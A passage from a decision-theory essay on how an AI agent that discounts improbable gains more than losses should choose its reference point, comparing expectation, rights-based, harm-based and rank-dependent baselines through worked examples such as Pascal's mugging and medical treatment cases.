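Adding consumption utility at full weight raises the ticket's score from −1,000 to just above 0, so the agent accepts the ticket. The stranger's offer scores about −10, so the agent refuses it. Both choices are right, but they depend on the agent giving losses and consumption utility exactly equal weight. If it gives losses slightly more weight, it turns down free tickets again, and if it gives them slightly less, it accepts the stranger's offer when the promised payoff is large enough. Baillon and colleagues warn that even with consumption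 utility, a model like this can prefer an option with a worse chance of reaching any given payoff level.

### Which expectation counts?

The agent expected a free ticket until it learned the price. If it updates its expectation immediately, its baseline may become having no ticket, and it then declines to pay under a state-by-state comparison. If it keeps the older expectation, it pays.

Kőszegi and Rabin use a person's older expectation as the baseline. Someone who hears five minutes in advance that she won't get a long-awaited $100 still feels the loss when the time comes. They admit that it takes judgment to decide which recent expectations matter. If a shopper has been thinking about a pair of shoes for weeks, her expectations from before she knew the price count, but if she first thinks of buying them when she sees them in the shop, only the shop's price counts. An AI agent may revise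 its forecasts thousands of times during a task, and the theory doesn't specify which forecast to use as the baseline.

The choice of baseline can be expensive. Suppose the shoes are worth $100 to the shopper, feelings of gain count as much as consumption, and losses count three times as much as gains. Under Kőszegi and Rabin's formula, she might pay up to $200 if she expected to buy the shoes, but no more than $50 if she didn't. They mention car dealers who promise a very low price and raise it once the customer is used to the idea of owning the car. Anyone who persuades a state-by-state asymmetric agent to expect a free ticket could then charge the agent almost 1,000 for it.

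Expectations deserve some weight because people rely on them. A family that expects a pension may already have bought a house. But a designer can include the harm from broken plans, at its actual size, in the utilities of the outcomes. The agent then has no reason to treat missing a one-in-a-million prize as a loss just because someone told it to expect a ticket.

### The reference points people use

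Baillon and colleagues tried to find out which reference points people actually use. They gave 139 students and employees of the Technical University of Moldova 70 choices between two gambles. Each person had a one-in-three chance of playing one of their choices for real money, with prizes of up to about a week's salary. The researchers then estimated how many people followed each of six rules:

| Baseline | Estimated share |
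|---|---|
| Status quo, meaning just the participation fee | 30% |
| MaxMin, the highest payoff that the person can be sure of getting | 30% |
| The gamble itself, with every outcome compared with every other | 20% |
| MinMax, the lower of the two gambles' best payoffs | 10% |
| The gamble's expected value | 6% |
| The most likely payoff | 1% |

Expectations did rather badly as baselines, considering how popular they are in economic theory. When the researchers removed probability weighting from the models that use a gamble as its own baseline, that baseline's share fell to 10%.

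In *How Many Mechanisms?*, Seror (2026) reanalysed the same choices and found that a model with these six reference points was rejected for only 1.4% of participants. That suggests the list is long enough, though it doesn't establish with certainty which rule each person used. In a larger set of lottery choices by 686 people, Seror looked for the smallest group of simple rules that could organize the data. Regret, which concerns forgone gains, was among the three most useful rules, but disappointment never was.

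MaxMin compares the worst outcome of each option and uses the better of the two as the baseline. In the promise, the worst outcomes are −10 and 0, so the baseline is 0 and an asymmetric agent refuses. In the hazard, they are −10 and −1 billion, so the baseline is −10. Leaving the hazard in place then scores about −990, so the agent pays to remove it. A stranger can't raise this baseline just by talking, because he would have to offer a guaranteed gain.

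In the long-shot rescue, the agent can guarantee only the disaster, so under MaxMin it treats escape as an improbable gain and doesn't try. This counts against MaxMin, even though what an agent can guarantee may seem a natural baseline. The experiment provides little evidence about long shots, because no probability in it was below 5%. Baillon and colleagues say it is unclear whether MaxMin would describe people's choices as well if the worst outcome were very unlikely.

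Mellers and Yin (2023), in *Reference-Point Theory*, also propose that when people choose between a sure thing and a gamble, the sure thing is the reference point. They add that people who feel good about the sure thing tend to be more sensitive to losses, while those who feel bad about it are often more sensitive to gains. If they are right, people facing a certain disaster might well give extra weight to the chance of escape, which is the opposite of what an asymmetric agent does. Human psychology therefore provides several baselines but no fixed asymmetry between gains and losses.

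### The best attainable future

The highest reasonable baseline is the best attainable future. Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) measures the present against something like it. Burning stars are wasting energy that an advanced civilization could use to support happy lives. Bostrom estimated that even if everyone in that civilization were a biological human, we would lose about 100 trillion potential lives for each second of delay in settling our supercluster of galaxies. He concluded that utilitarians should care more about making sure that humanity eventually settles it than about how soon.

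Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) defines an existential risk as one that threatens the early extinction of intelligent life from Earth or the "permanent and drastic destruction" of its potential for desirable development. This makes lost potential part of the definition of a catastrophe. Bostrom was working with expected value, so he didn't need to say whether an unrealized future is a loss or a missed gain, but an agent that discounts small probabilities of gains and losses differently has to decide which it is.

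If the agent measures from the best attainable future, no option can do better than the baseline. The threshold below which it ignores chances of gain therefore never applies, and it ranks its options by expected utility. It pays in all four test cases, including the promise, even though the designer added the threshold to stop it from chasing tiny chances of enormous value.

The size of the baseline also matters when the agent values a reduction in the risk of extinction. Suppose it can lower the risk by 1 in 10 billion. About 8 billion people are alive, so if only their deaths count as losses, this saves about 0.8 lives in expectation. Bostrom's 2013 paper gives a conservative estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives. If those count too, the same reduction saves about a million lives in expectation.

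Kosonen's donor can buy a reduction of this size for $10,000. The same money would save about 2.5 lives if she spent it on malaria nets. She should therefore buy the nets if only present people count, and fund AI safety work if future people count too.

An asymmetric agent that treats future lives as gains doesn't necessarily ignore them. Suppose its baseline is a world in which everyone now alive lives out a normal life and nobody comes after them. A long future is then a gain, but the agent still counts it if its probability is above t. In that case, lowering the risk of extinction is again worth about a million lives. If the agent's baseline is doing nothing, it ignores the reduction in risk, as Kosonen's donor would. With either baseline, it ignores any future that is too improbable.

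The best attainable future differs most from a more modest baseline in that last case. Bostrom also considers a future with at least 10⁵² lives, most of them digital. Suppose the agent gives this future a one-in-a-billion chance if humanity survives. With the modest baseline, the agent ignores this future. With the best attainable future as the baseline, the same small reduction in risk is worth 10³³ lives, which outweighs anything the agent could do for people now alive. Someone who wants the agent to resist Pascal's mugging therefore can't also use the best attainable future as its baseline.

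### Extinction, stagnation and mediocrity

Extinction is a loss for the people it kills. It would also destroy languages, institutions and works of art, which Cohen's principle gives us reason to preserve. Most people expect humanity to continue for at least a few more generations, so the absence of those generations is also a loss relative to an expectation baseline.

One can argue that unlived lives are missed gains because nobody is deprived of them. A couple who decide not to have a child haven't taken anything from the child. A utilitarian can answer that the world contains less happiness either way, so it doesn't matter whether the loss belongs to anyone. That is a good reason to count future lives, but it applies equally to the mugger's happy days, so it supports giving up the asymmetry between gains and losses more than it supports a particular baseline.

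Permanent stagnation is harder to classify. Bostrom calculated his figure of 10¹⁶ lives by assuming that Earth could support a billion people at a time for a billion years. Humanity could do that without ever advancing beyond today's technology. A stagnant civilization might therefore include all of those lives and fall short only of a much higher baseline.

There is still some reason to call it a loss. If an accident leaves a promising student unable to finish her studies, she has lost something real, even if she is no worse off than she was the day before. But her career was likely and would have been her own, whereas humanity's greatest possibilities may be very unlikely, and most of the people who would enjoy them don't exist yet. The comparison works best for futures that we had a good chance of reaching.

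In his *Better Futures* essays of 2025, the philosopher William MacAskill argues that a mediocre future could be a bigger problem than extinction. He measures futures on a scale where extinction is roughly 0 and the best feasible future is 1. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and its future is worth 0.1 on average if it does. Raising the chance of survival to 100% would add 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. Raising that average to 1 instead would add 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, or 36 times as much.

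MacAskill's comparison uses expected value, so it doesn't depend on a baseline, but an asymmetric agent's answer does. Suppose a project has a one-in-a-million chance of turning a mediocre future into one of the best. If the agent measures from the mediocre future it expects, the project offers an improbable gain, and the agent ignores it. If the agent measures from the best feasible future, the project prevents part of a loss, and the agent counts it in full.

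Which description fits better may depend on why the future is mediocre. If it falls short because people keep billions of animals or digital minds in misery, those beings suffer real losses even without comparison to a utopia. If everyone is happy but the population is far smaller than it could have been, it is hard to identify anyone who has lost anything. Calling that future a loss would make more sense if someone had a claim to the better one.

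## Rights and duties as the baseline

Claims can serve as a baseline for everyday outcomes too. If a shop takes your money and keeps the goods, you have lost something, even though you never had the goods and may not have expected the shop to deliver them. The obvious explanation is that the shop owes you the goods. On this view, a person loses when they get less than others owe them and gains when they get more. The idea suits an asymmetric agent because a mugger can't give anyone a right to a prize just by rephrasing his offer.

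### Threats and offers

Philosophers have developed this idea in debates about coercion. In "Coercion" (1969), Robert Nozick compared proposals with the normal and expected course of events. On his account, a proposal is a threat if it makes the consequences of someone's action worse than they would have been in that course of events, and an offer if it makes them better. According to *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, most later philosophical accounts of coercion also rely on a baseline.

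"Expected" can mean what will probably happen or what morality requires, and Nozick used the example of a slave owner to separate the two meanings. The owner beats his slave every morning, whatever the slave does. One day he proposes to skip the next beating if the slave performs a certain task. This is an offer if the baseline is what normally happens, but a threat if the baseline is what morality requires, which is no beating at all.

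In 1975, Hillel Steiner proposed a formal test that makes the difference easy to calculate. *Coercive Offers* explains and criticizes it. Let a be the value to the recipient of accepting the proposal, b the value of refusing it, and n the value of what would have happened without it. The proposal is an offer if a > b = n and a threat if n > a > b. If a > n > b, it is a mixture of the two, which Steiner called a throffer. Suppose a beating has a utility of −10 and the task a utility of −3. For the other proposals, the table uses the expected utilities from the earlier examples.

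| Proposal | n | a | b | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slave owner, with n as the normal course | −10 | −3 | −10 | Offer |
| Slave owner, with n as the morally required course | 0 | −3 | −10 | Threat |
| Stranger's promise of 1 billion | 0 | 990 | 0 | Offer |
| Yudkowsky's threat, with Bostrom's numbers | 0 | −1 | −100 | Threat |
| Revocable ticket that the agent would otherwise have kept for free | 1,000 | 990 | 0 | Threat |
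| Revocable ticket that was about to lapse anyway | 0 | 990 | 0 | Offer |

The last two rows help classify cases involving the revocable ticket, which has the same outcomes as the promise. Someone who steps in to cancel a ticket and demands 10 to leave it alone is making a threat, while proposing to renew an expiring ticket for 10 is an offer.

Nozick resolved the slave case by using as the baseline whichever course of events, normal or morally required, the recipient prefers. The slave would prefer not to be beaten, so the proposal is a threat. In another of his cases, a dealer who normally sells drugs to an addict says that today he will supply them only if the addict beats someone up. Morality presumably requires the dealer not to supply drugs at all, but the addict prefers the normal course, so this is a threat too. An agent that followed Nozick's rule would always use the higher of the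 two baselines, so going without anything it normally received would count as a loss.

The lecture handout *Coercion* (2026) explains Harry Frankfurt's objection to using the normal course of events as a baseline. A merchant who raises his prices makes his customers worse off than they normally are, but he is only making them a worse offer.

Alan Wertheimer's *Coercion* (1987) handles such cases with a moralised baseline, which depends on what people have a right to. A proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave the recipient with less than they have a right to. Customers have no right to yesterday's prices, so the merchant isn't threatening them. The slave has a right not to be beaten, so his owner is threatening him. The addict has no right to buy drugs, so on this baseline the dealer's nasty proposal is still an offer.

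Suppose a passer-by finds a man drowning and says he will rescue him only for $10,000. This is a threat if the passer-by has a duty to rescue the man anyway, and an offer if he doesn't. We can't determine which it is from the state of the water, the amount of money or the man's chances of survival.

### Harming and failing to benefit

The same question comes up when philosophers try to define harm. According to the counterfactual comparative account, an act harms someone if she would have been better off, on balance, without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, call this the most widely accepted definition, but it can count a mere failure to benefit someone as a harm. If Alice considers giving Bob her golf clubs but keeps them, Bob is worse off than if she had given them to him, yet hardly anyone would say she has harmed him. But if Alice is a clerk in a golf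 shop and Bob has already paid for the clubs, keeping them does seem to harm him.

A doctor who withholds a drug is like the clerk. Suppose clinical guidelines require her to give the drug, she fails to, and the patient dies of a disease it would have cured. She hasn't done anything to the patient, but most people would say she harmed him. If a stranger with no duty of care had withheld the drug, we might think badly of him, but we would probably say only that he failed to help.

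In *Harming In Context*, Norcross (2005) attributes such differences to context. Saying that an act harmed someone means that it left her worse off than some alternative would have, and the context of the conversation determines which alternative is appropriate. The alternative might be standard treatment in a hospital inquiry, or walking past in a discussion of the stranger. Norcross treats the comparisons themselves as the basic moral facts.

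Ben Eggleston objects to this view in *Some Acts Really Harm*, arguing that we need a definite answer about whether an act harmed someone, both in everyday life and in tort law, which deals with compensation for injuries. Sinnott-Armstrong, in *From Contextualism to Contrastivism in Moral Theory*, finds it difficult to specify the context and the appropriate alternative. *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm* defends the counterfactual account by appealing to the sensitivity of counterfactual comparisons to context, but Carlson argues in *More Problems for the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm and Benefit* that this sensitivity doesn't solve the account's problems.

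An asymmetric agent has a more practical reason to avoid contextualism. The mugger takes part in the conversation, so if he talks long enough about what the agent could have had, winning the prize may become the appropriate alternative. Refusing him would then count as a harm. Norcross can accept this because he doesn't treat harm as morally basic, but an agent that gives full weight only to losses can't.

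### Harm measured from a default action

Engineers can't leave the comparison to the mood of a conversation, so formal definitions make it an explicit input. Richens and colleagues compare an action with a default action. In each state of the world, the harm is the amount of utility the person would have gained from the default action instead, or zero if she would have gained nothing:

harm(a) = Σ p(s) × max(0, u(default in s) − u(a in s))

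Benefit is defined like harm, but with the two utilities swapped, so benefit minus harm equals the difference in expected utility between the action and the default. An asymmetric agent that takes the default action as its baseline calculates losses with the same formula as harm.

Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both lead to a survival rate of 80%, but according to Richens and colleagues, doctors systematically prefer the first. Assume that surviving has a utility of 1, dying has a utility of 0, and a patient's responses to the disease and to each treatment are independent. The results are as follows:

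| Action | Survival | Benefit over no treatment | Harm compared with no treatment | Harm compared with treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Treatment 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.16 |

If the default is no treatment, treatment 2 harms the 10% of patients who would have recovered by themselves but die from the drug. Treatment 1 harms nobody. The last column gives the comparison for the doctor whose guidelines require treatment 1. If he does nothing, the expected harm is 0.3, because 30% of patients would die untreated but survive with treatment 1. For the passing stranger, the default is no treatment, so the expected harm of doing nothing is 0.

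Richens and colleagues leave the choice of default to the practitioner. They compare it with choosing a control group for a drug trial, where the definition of a treatment effect doesn't determine what the treatment should be compared with. This is reasonable for a measuring tool, but the designer of an asymmetric agent wanted to know which baseline was right, and she can't get that from the formula.

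Their harm-averse agent maximizes expected utility minus λ times the expected harm, where the number λ sets how heavily the agent weighs the harm it causes. Like Gul's extra weight on disappointing outcomes, this penalty gives little protection against the stranger, because a large enough promise outweighs it for any fixed λ.

### Harm measured from a default utility

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, compare outcomes with a default utility, d, which needn't be the result of any particular action. An act harms someone if two conditions hold:

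1. The outcome has a utility below d.
2. The act, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

The harm is strict if, in addition, the alternative would not actually have led to something worse.

In their example, an autonomous car will hit a stationary car in 8 seconds, but its driver, Bob, would need 10 seconds to take over. The car swerves into a safety fence. Bob's injuries have a utility of 0.5, compared with 0 for the collision and 1 for no injury. If d is 1, the first condition holds. The second holds because their theory of causation lets us keep fixed the fact that Bob's car didn't hit the other one, in which case he would have been unhurt without the swerve. So the swerve harmed him. The harm isn't strict if the only alternative was doing nothing, which would have led to the collision. Bob replies that the car could have alerted him and that he would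 have steered around the obstacle. If he is right, adding that alternative makes the harm strict. If d is 0.5, the swerve didn't harm him at all.

The modeler chooses the default d and has to justify it. Beckers and colleagues give no general recipe and consider this flexibility an advantage. A waiter who gets no tip may be harmed in the United States, where he depends on tips, but not in a European country where nobody expects to leave one. The causal structure and the utilities can be the same in both countries, so the difference in harm comes entirely from the default.

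*Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) shows how much the choice of baseline can matter. Medication keeps a patient stable, with a utility of 0.5. Surgery cures her completely, with a utility of 1, but has a probability p of killing her, with a utility of 0. If the baseline d is full health, surgery is less harmful whenever p is below a half. If d is 0.5 because she has got used to the medication, the medication does no harm and surgery has an expected harm of 0.5p. Someone who minimizes harm then rejects surgery however small p is. This asymmetry is even stronger than the one the threshold creates, because a cure counts for nothing even when it is almost certain.

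In another of their examples, a car that drives at the speed limit has a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal crash, and driving at 80% of the limit halves the risk. A quick, safe trip has a utility of 1, a slower safe trip 0.9, and a fatal crash −1 million. The expected utility is about 0 at the limit and 0.4 at the lower speed, yet most people prefer to drive at the limit. To match this preference, Beckers and colleagues treat the probability of a crash as zero, which is the opposite of asymmetric discounting. They suggest that people may reasonably accept higher risks from activities that are part of normal life. That might explain the driving example, but it would be a dangerous principle for the operator of a reactor.

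### Objections and later replies

The two groups have criticized each other at length. Beckers and colleagues object that if the default is no treatment, a hospital that treats nobody harms nobody. Richens and colleagues reply that a default action is only a point of comparison, so the default can itself be harmful compared with something else.

In response, they offer a case about a drowning soldier. His officer has a responsibility to help him if he can, but decides not to swim out, and an enemy sniper shoots the soldier. If the officer had tried, a different sniper would have shot the soldier instead. The officer's choice made no difference, but he counts as harming the soldier under the definition that uses a default utility, because that definition lets us imagine the officer swimming out while holding fixed the fact that the second sniper didn't fire.

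Assumptions about rights can easily enter the default, as another example shows. Five patients will die without transplants, and a hospital could save them by killing Billy, a healthy passer-by, for his organs. Beckers and colleagues set the default as everyone continuing in their current state of health, and conclude that killing Billy harms him while leaving him alone harms nobody. But it doesn't seem to follow that leaving him alone harms nobody. Each patient's death is worse than their current state, and the transplant would have prevented it, so both conditions for harm hold for all five. The intended answer requires a default that gives Billy, rather than the patients, a right to his organs.

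Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, raise a problem that arises when the default changes over time. They imagine three ways of dealing with latent tuberculosis:

| Option | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 die, 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis, 1/2 recover with side effects |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop multiple drug-resistant tuberculosis, 1/6 recover without side effects |

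They rank the outcomes, from worst to best, as death, extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis, multiple drug-resistant tuberculosis, latent tuberculosis and the two kinds of recovery. Strong antibiotics leave at least half of patients better off than no treatment, and weak antibiotics leave at least half better off than strong ones. But between two-thirds and five-sixths of patients would do better with no treatment than with weak antibiotics. A hospital that compared each new drug with its current standard could therefore adopt strong antibiotics, then replace them with weak ones, and leave most patients worse off than if it had never treated them.

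This cycle depends only on how many patients do worse, not on how much worse they do. Richens and colleagues' measure weights harms by size and compares every option with one default, so the cycle isn't a direct objection to it. The cycle is still a reason to be careful about treating "standard practice" as what people have a right to, because standard practice changes.

Later work on AI safety still uses a reference point. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes the default utility as the expected or "normal" one, which is ambiguous in the same way as Nozick's phrase. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) measures harm relative to a baseline decision.

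*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two actions directly, so it doesn't need a default. It measures how often the action that does better on average leaves someone worse off than the other would have. In both the promise and the hazard, paying does better on average but almost always leaves the agent slightly worse off, so an agent that only wanted to keep this harm rate low would refuse to pay in either case.

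### Is the distinction only a framing effect?

Rights can provide the baseline only if the difference between harming people and not helping them is real. In *Philosophical intuitions and psychological theory* (1998), Tamara Horowitz argued that prospect theory could explain why people believe in this difference. She examined a thought experiment by the philosopher Warren Quinn. In one version, you can save either five people or one person somewhere else, and most people think you may save the five. In the other, you can reach the five only by driving over someone trapped on the road, and most people think you mustn't do that.

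According to Horowitz, we think of the person in the first version as about to die, so saving him would be a gain that you forgo. We think of the person on the road as safe, so his death is a loss. Losses feel worse than forgone gains of the same size, so the second choice seems wrong. If this explanation is complete, the distinction depends on which baseline we happen to use, much as in the disease problem.

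Kamm (1998), in *Moral Intuitions, Cognitive Psychology, and the Harming-Versus-Not-Aiding Distinction*, replied that the distinction between harming and not aiding doesn't always match the distinction between causing a loss and preventing a gain. A stranger who doesn't rescue a drowning swimmer lets him lose a life he already has, but doesn't harm him in the way an attacker would. Someone who steals a donated kidney on its way to a patient prevents a gain, yet surely harms her. So people can't be judging harm only by whether someone ends up below her starting point.

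Others sided with Kamm for different reasons. *Reflective moral equilibrium and psychological theory* (1999) argues that Horowitz misunderstands how people reflect on their first reactions and decide which to keep. Dreisbach argues in *Impact of Psychological Research on Moral Theory* that nobody has shown that prospect theory explains moral choices under uncertainty better than its rivals.

Kamm's position seems stronger, though Horowitz's explanation may still be right about some cases. Even if the distinction is real, it wouldn't justify ignoring a benefit just because it is improbable.

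### Testing the baseline

The test cases now need an extra fact, namely who owes what to whom. With t at 1/10,000, the agent chooses as follows:

| Case | Claim | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Promise | Nobody owes the agent the prize | Refuses |
| Hazard at a reactor that the agent must keep safe | People nearby have a right to its protection | Pays |
| Natural hazard, with no duty to prevent it | None | Unsettled |
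| Long-shot rescue by a lifeguard | The victim has a right to an attempt, even at these odds | Pays |
| Revocable ticket, guaranteed free by contract | The agent has a right to keep it for nothing | Pays |
| Revocable ticket that the issuer may cancel at will | None | Refuses |

The first row shows the main advantage of this baseline. The mugger can't make the missing billion a loss without changing the facts, however often he says "you will miss out on a billion." The baseline also explains why a reactor monitor, whose position is like the doctor's, shouldn't measure gains and losses from inaction. A writing assistant perhaps may, because its position is like the passing stranger's.

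A baseline of rights and duties protects the agent less well from threats. The people whom Yudkowsky's mugger says he will kill have a right to live, so their deaths would be losses and the agent pays him. A designer could count as losses only the agent's own failures to do what it owes people, on the grounds that the mugger alone would be violating the victims' rights. But then the agent might also ignore a murder it could easily prevent, unless it has a duty to prevent murders.

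The need for a moral theory becomes serious here, because the agent has to know which duties it has, how much it must sacrifice to fulfil them and whether they cover one-in-a-million chances. Some theories would give the designer the opposite of what she wants. Under strict expected-value utilitarianism, for example, morality requires whatever has the highest expected utility. In the stranger's offer, that means paying him, so paying becomes the baseline and the agent pays.

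A theory with more limited duties avoids this, but in the rows about the reactor and the lifeguard, the duty already determines the choice. An agent that knows it must protect the reactor can do so without calculating a score. The baseline is useful mainly when duties leave the agent free to choose, as with the promise. In those cases, a designer could use a short list of rights from contracts, laws and professional rules. This would be much easier than settling moral philosophy, though the list would be incomplete.

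Future people are a hard case for such a list. Someone would have to decide whether they have any claims before they exist and, if so, whether those claims include a right to a decent life, to existence, or to the best life anyone could have given them.

A baseline of rights and duties has another gap when it is applied to natural hazards. An asteroid can't violate anyone's rights, and if nobody has a duty to deflect it, the people it kills still receive everything they are owed. The designer could count everything that people have no claim to as a gain, but then the agent would ignore a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the impact. She could instead say that everyone is entitled to stay alive whatever the danger. The asteroid would then cause a loss, but the reason would be that death is bad for its victims, whether or not anyone owed them protection. Beckers and colleagues accept that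 natural events can cause harm. In their heart attack example, the default is being alive, which is a standard of well-being and doesn't depend on a theory of rights.

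## Treating gains and losses differently without a movable baseline

Counting every death as a loss, whoever was responsible for it, measures outcomes against a fixed standard of well-being. A designer could extend this to everything the agent values by setting a neutral level, a fixed zero of utility. Or she could stop sorting outcomes into gains and losses. The agent would then discount an improbable good outcome because it ranks above an option's other possible outcomes, or because extra resources eventually add almost no utility. These rules depend only on the outcomes and their probabilities, so a stranger can't change the agent's choice by rephrasing his offer.

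### A fixed neutral level

The baseline formula divides gains into layers and ignores the improbable ones. In a variant that Kosonen calls Absolutist Stochastic Discounting, the layers start from an objective zero and cover everything the agent ends up with, not just the change its choice makes. Her rule treats good and bad outcomes alike. To make it one-sided, count the bad outcomes in full:

V₀(X) = good − bad

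good = Σ (uₖ − uₖ₋₁) × P(utility ≥ uₖ), over the positive levels with P(utility ≥ uₖ) ≥ t, where u₀ = 0

bad = Σ p(o) × |u(o)|, over every outcome o below zero

Kosonen uses a bank account to show how final utilities can change an agent's choice. Let t be 0.02 and let each dollar be worth 1. An agent can have $1 for certain, or take a gamble that pays $10 with probability 0.99 and costs $1,000 with probability 0.01. With no money, the agent ignores the improbable loss under her symmetric rule and takes the gamble, which scores 9.9. With $2,000 in the bank, it would still have $1,000 after losing, so every outcome is positive. The gamble now scores 1,000 + 0.99 × 1,010 ≈ 2,000 and the safe dollar scores 2,001, so the agent takes the dollar.

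The one-sided rule favours the safe dollar in both situations, because it never ignores a loss. But whether it ignores a small chance of a gain depends on how much money the agent already has. Suppose a ticket costs $1 and gives a 1% chance of a net gain of $1,000. If the agent has $2,000 in the bank, it ignores the prize and refuses the ticket. If it owes $2,000, it would still be in debt after winning, so it counts every outcome in full and buys the ticket.

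The same thing happens in the four test cases. The next table shows the agent's choices for three values of everything else it cares about, with t set back to 1/10,000.

| Case | Everything else is worth 0 | Everything else is worth 2 billion | Everything else is worth −2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise | Refuses | Refuses | Pays |
| Hazard | Pays | Pays | Pays |
| Long-shot rescue | Pays | Refuses | Pays |
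| Revocable ticket | Refuses | Refuses | Pays |

In the middle column, the disaster in the rescue case would leave a total of 1 billion. Escaping it would raise the total to 2 billion, but the agent ignores the extra 1 billion because its probability is one in a million. In the last column, the agent pays the stranger because his prize would only make a terrible situation less bad.

The agent refuses the promise and attempts the rescue only if everything else is worth between about −10 million and 990 million. If its utilities measure how good the whole world is, nobody can tell whether the total falls in that range. Kosonen points out that the total might include the past. She compares this with the objection that, if we should maximize average welfare, the case for having a child could depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were. Under the one-sided rule, evidence that ancient life was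 much worse than historians had thought could lower the agent's estimate of the total below zero and lead it to pay the stranger. Leaving out the past doesn't solve the problem, because the welfare of people in distant places would still count. *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) examines two arguments that use this kind of dependence to defend fanaticism.

If the designer leaves out everything the agent can't affect, she reintroduces a baseline, because she is then comparing each option with what would happen anyway.

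It is also unclear where the zero should be. For a person's life, zero might be the point at which living is no better than not existing. A database or a forest has no such obvious point.

### Ranking outcomes from worst to best

Kosonen also discusses Tail Discounting, a rule from Beckstead and Thomas that doesn't need a zero. The agent orders a prospect's outcomes from worst to best, cuts off a probability of t at each end and takes the expected utility of the middle. A one-sided version cuts off only the best outcomes:

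S(X) = 1/(1 − t) × ∫ q(x) dx, from x = 0 to x = 1 − t

Here q(x) is the utility at position x when the outcomes are lined up from the worst at 0 to the best at 1, each taking up a length equal to its probability.

Financial risk managers use the same calculation, called expected shortfall, to find the average loss in the worst cases. The integral in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* is the one above with the sign reversed, so that a loss is positive. A bank might average the worst 5% of cases, but with t at 1/10,000 the agent averages the worst 99.99%.

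Taking an average is important here. *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) contrasts expected shortfall with an older measure, value at risk, which gives only the smallest loss within the worst cases. If a bank applied value at risk to the worst 5% of cases, a one-in-a-million disaster wouldn't affect the result. *Expected Shortfall* also criticizes value at risk for failing one of the axioms of a coherent risk measure, and calls talk of non-coherent measures "useless and dangerous".

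The rank rule gives these scores in the test cases:

| Case | Paying | Not paying | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise | −10 | 0 | Refuses |
| Hazard | −10 | about −1,000 | Pays |
| Long-shot rescue | −1,000,000,010 | −1,000,000,000 | Refuses |
| Revocable ticket | −10 | 0 | Refuses |

In the promise, the prize is at the top of the line, well inside the part the agent cuts off. In the hazard, the disaster is at the bottom, so the cut removes only some of the uneventful outcomes and the agent counts the whole risk.

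These choices don't depend on where we set zero. If we add 100 to every outcome, every q(x) and every score rise by 100, so the options stay in the same order. A rule with this property is called shift-invariant. An agent with $2,000 in the bank and one that owes $2,000 therefore make the same choices, and the welfare of ancient Egyptians doesn't affect the choice if it is a known, fixed amount.

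#### Sign and rank

A sign-dependent rule gives an outcome a different weight depending on whether it is above or below some reference point. A rank-dependent rule gives it a weight that depends on how it compares with the same option's other outcomes. The economist John Quiggin proposed a theory of the second kind in 1982, and the philosopher Lara Buchak defended one in *Risk and Rationality* (2013). In such theories, the agent starts with the worst outcome, u₁, and adds each improvement, weighted by a function w of the chance of getting at least that much:

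value = u₁ + Σ w(P(utility ≥ uₖ)) × (uₖ − uₖ₋₁)

If w(p) = p, this is expected utility. The rank rule uses w(p) = (p − t)/(1 − t) when p is above t and 0 otherwise. Subtracting a billion from every outcome can turn all the gains into losses, but it can't change which outcome is best.

This choice of w also removes the jump at the threshold. With the layered formulas, a prize of 1 billion is worth nothing if its probability is just below 1/10,000 and about 100,000 if its probability is just above. With the rank rule, the agent counts only the part of the probability that exceeds the threshold t, so it treats a 1 in 5,000 chance as roughly 1 in 10,000 and gives almost no weight to a chance barely above t.

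The rank rule also treats small reductions in risk more sensibly than an inaction baseline does. Kosonen's donor ignored her chance of preventing a catastrophe because it was only 1 in 10 billion. Under the rank rule, she considers the catastrophe's total probability of 1 in 1,000, which is at the bottom of the line. Reducing it by 1 in 10 billion raises the average, so the donation counts for slightly more than its full expected value.

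Each asteroid crew's choice depends on what it expects the other crews to do. If the Earth has almost no chance of surviving, one more defence system adds a tiny probability within the range that each crew ignores, so no crew wants to go first. Once enough other crews are trying for the chance of survival to exceed 1/10,000, each further attempt counts in full. The crews may therefore all try or all give up.

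Pruss (2022), in *How to discount small probabilities*, proposes a similar method that trims both ends and also needs no neutral level. It replaces extreme utilities with a less extreme cut-off value rather than removing them. One of his examples is a game that pays K dollars, where K is a random whole number between −1 and some huge N. The game is obviously good, although every single result is extremely improbable, and trimming only the ends leaves nearly all of it intact.

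Researchers already use expected shortfall to train language models, often under the name conditional value at risk. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that takes a target risk level as input and gives more cautious responses when the level is lower. The examples use levels from 0.2 to 0.8, so even the least cautious leaves out the best 20% of outcomes, whereas an asymmetric agent would leave out only the best 0.01%.

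### When the agent already has a ticket

Shift-invariance covers only fixed amounts. Suppose the agent already has a 1-in-1,000 chance of a prize worth 1 billion, independent of the stranger's offer and the agent's choice. If it refuses the offer, it cuts off the best 1/10,000 and still counts a probability of 0.0009, which is worth about 900,000. If it pays, the chance of winning at least one prize rises by almost one in a million. The part it cuts off already consisted entirely of wins, so the extra probability falls in the part it counts. Paying now scores about 989 more than refusing, so the agent pays.

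The other prize doesn't have to be as large as the promised one. A 1-in-1,000 chance of anything worth more than about 10 million is enough. The agent then treats the stranger's prize as if it were worth only as much as the other prize, but one-millionth of 10 million is still 10, the price of the offer.

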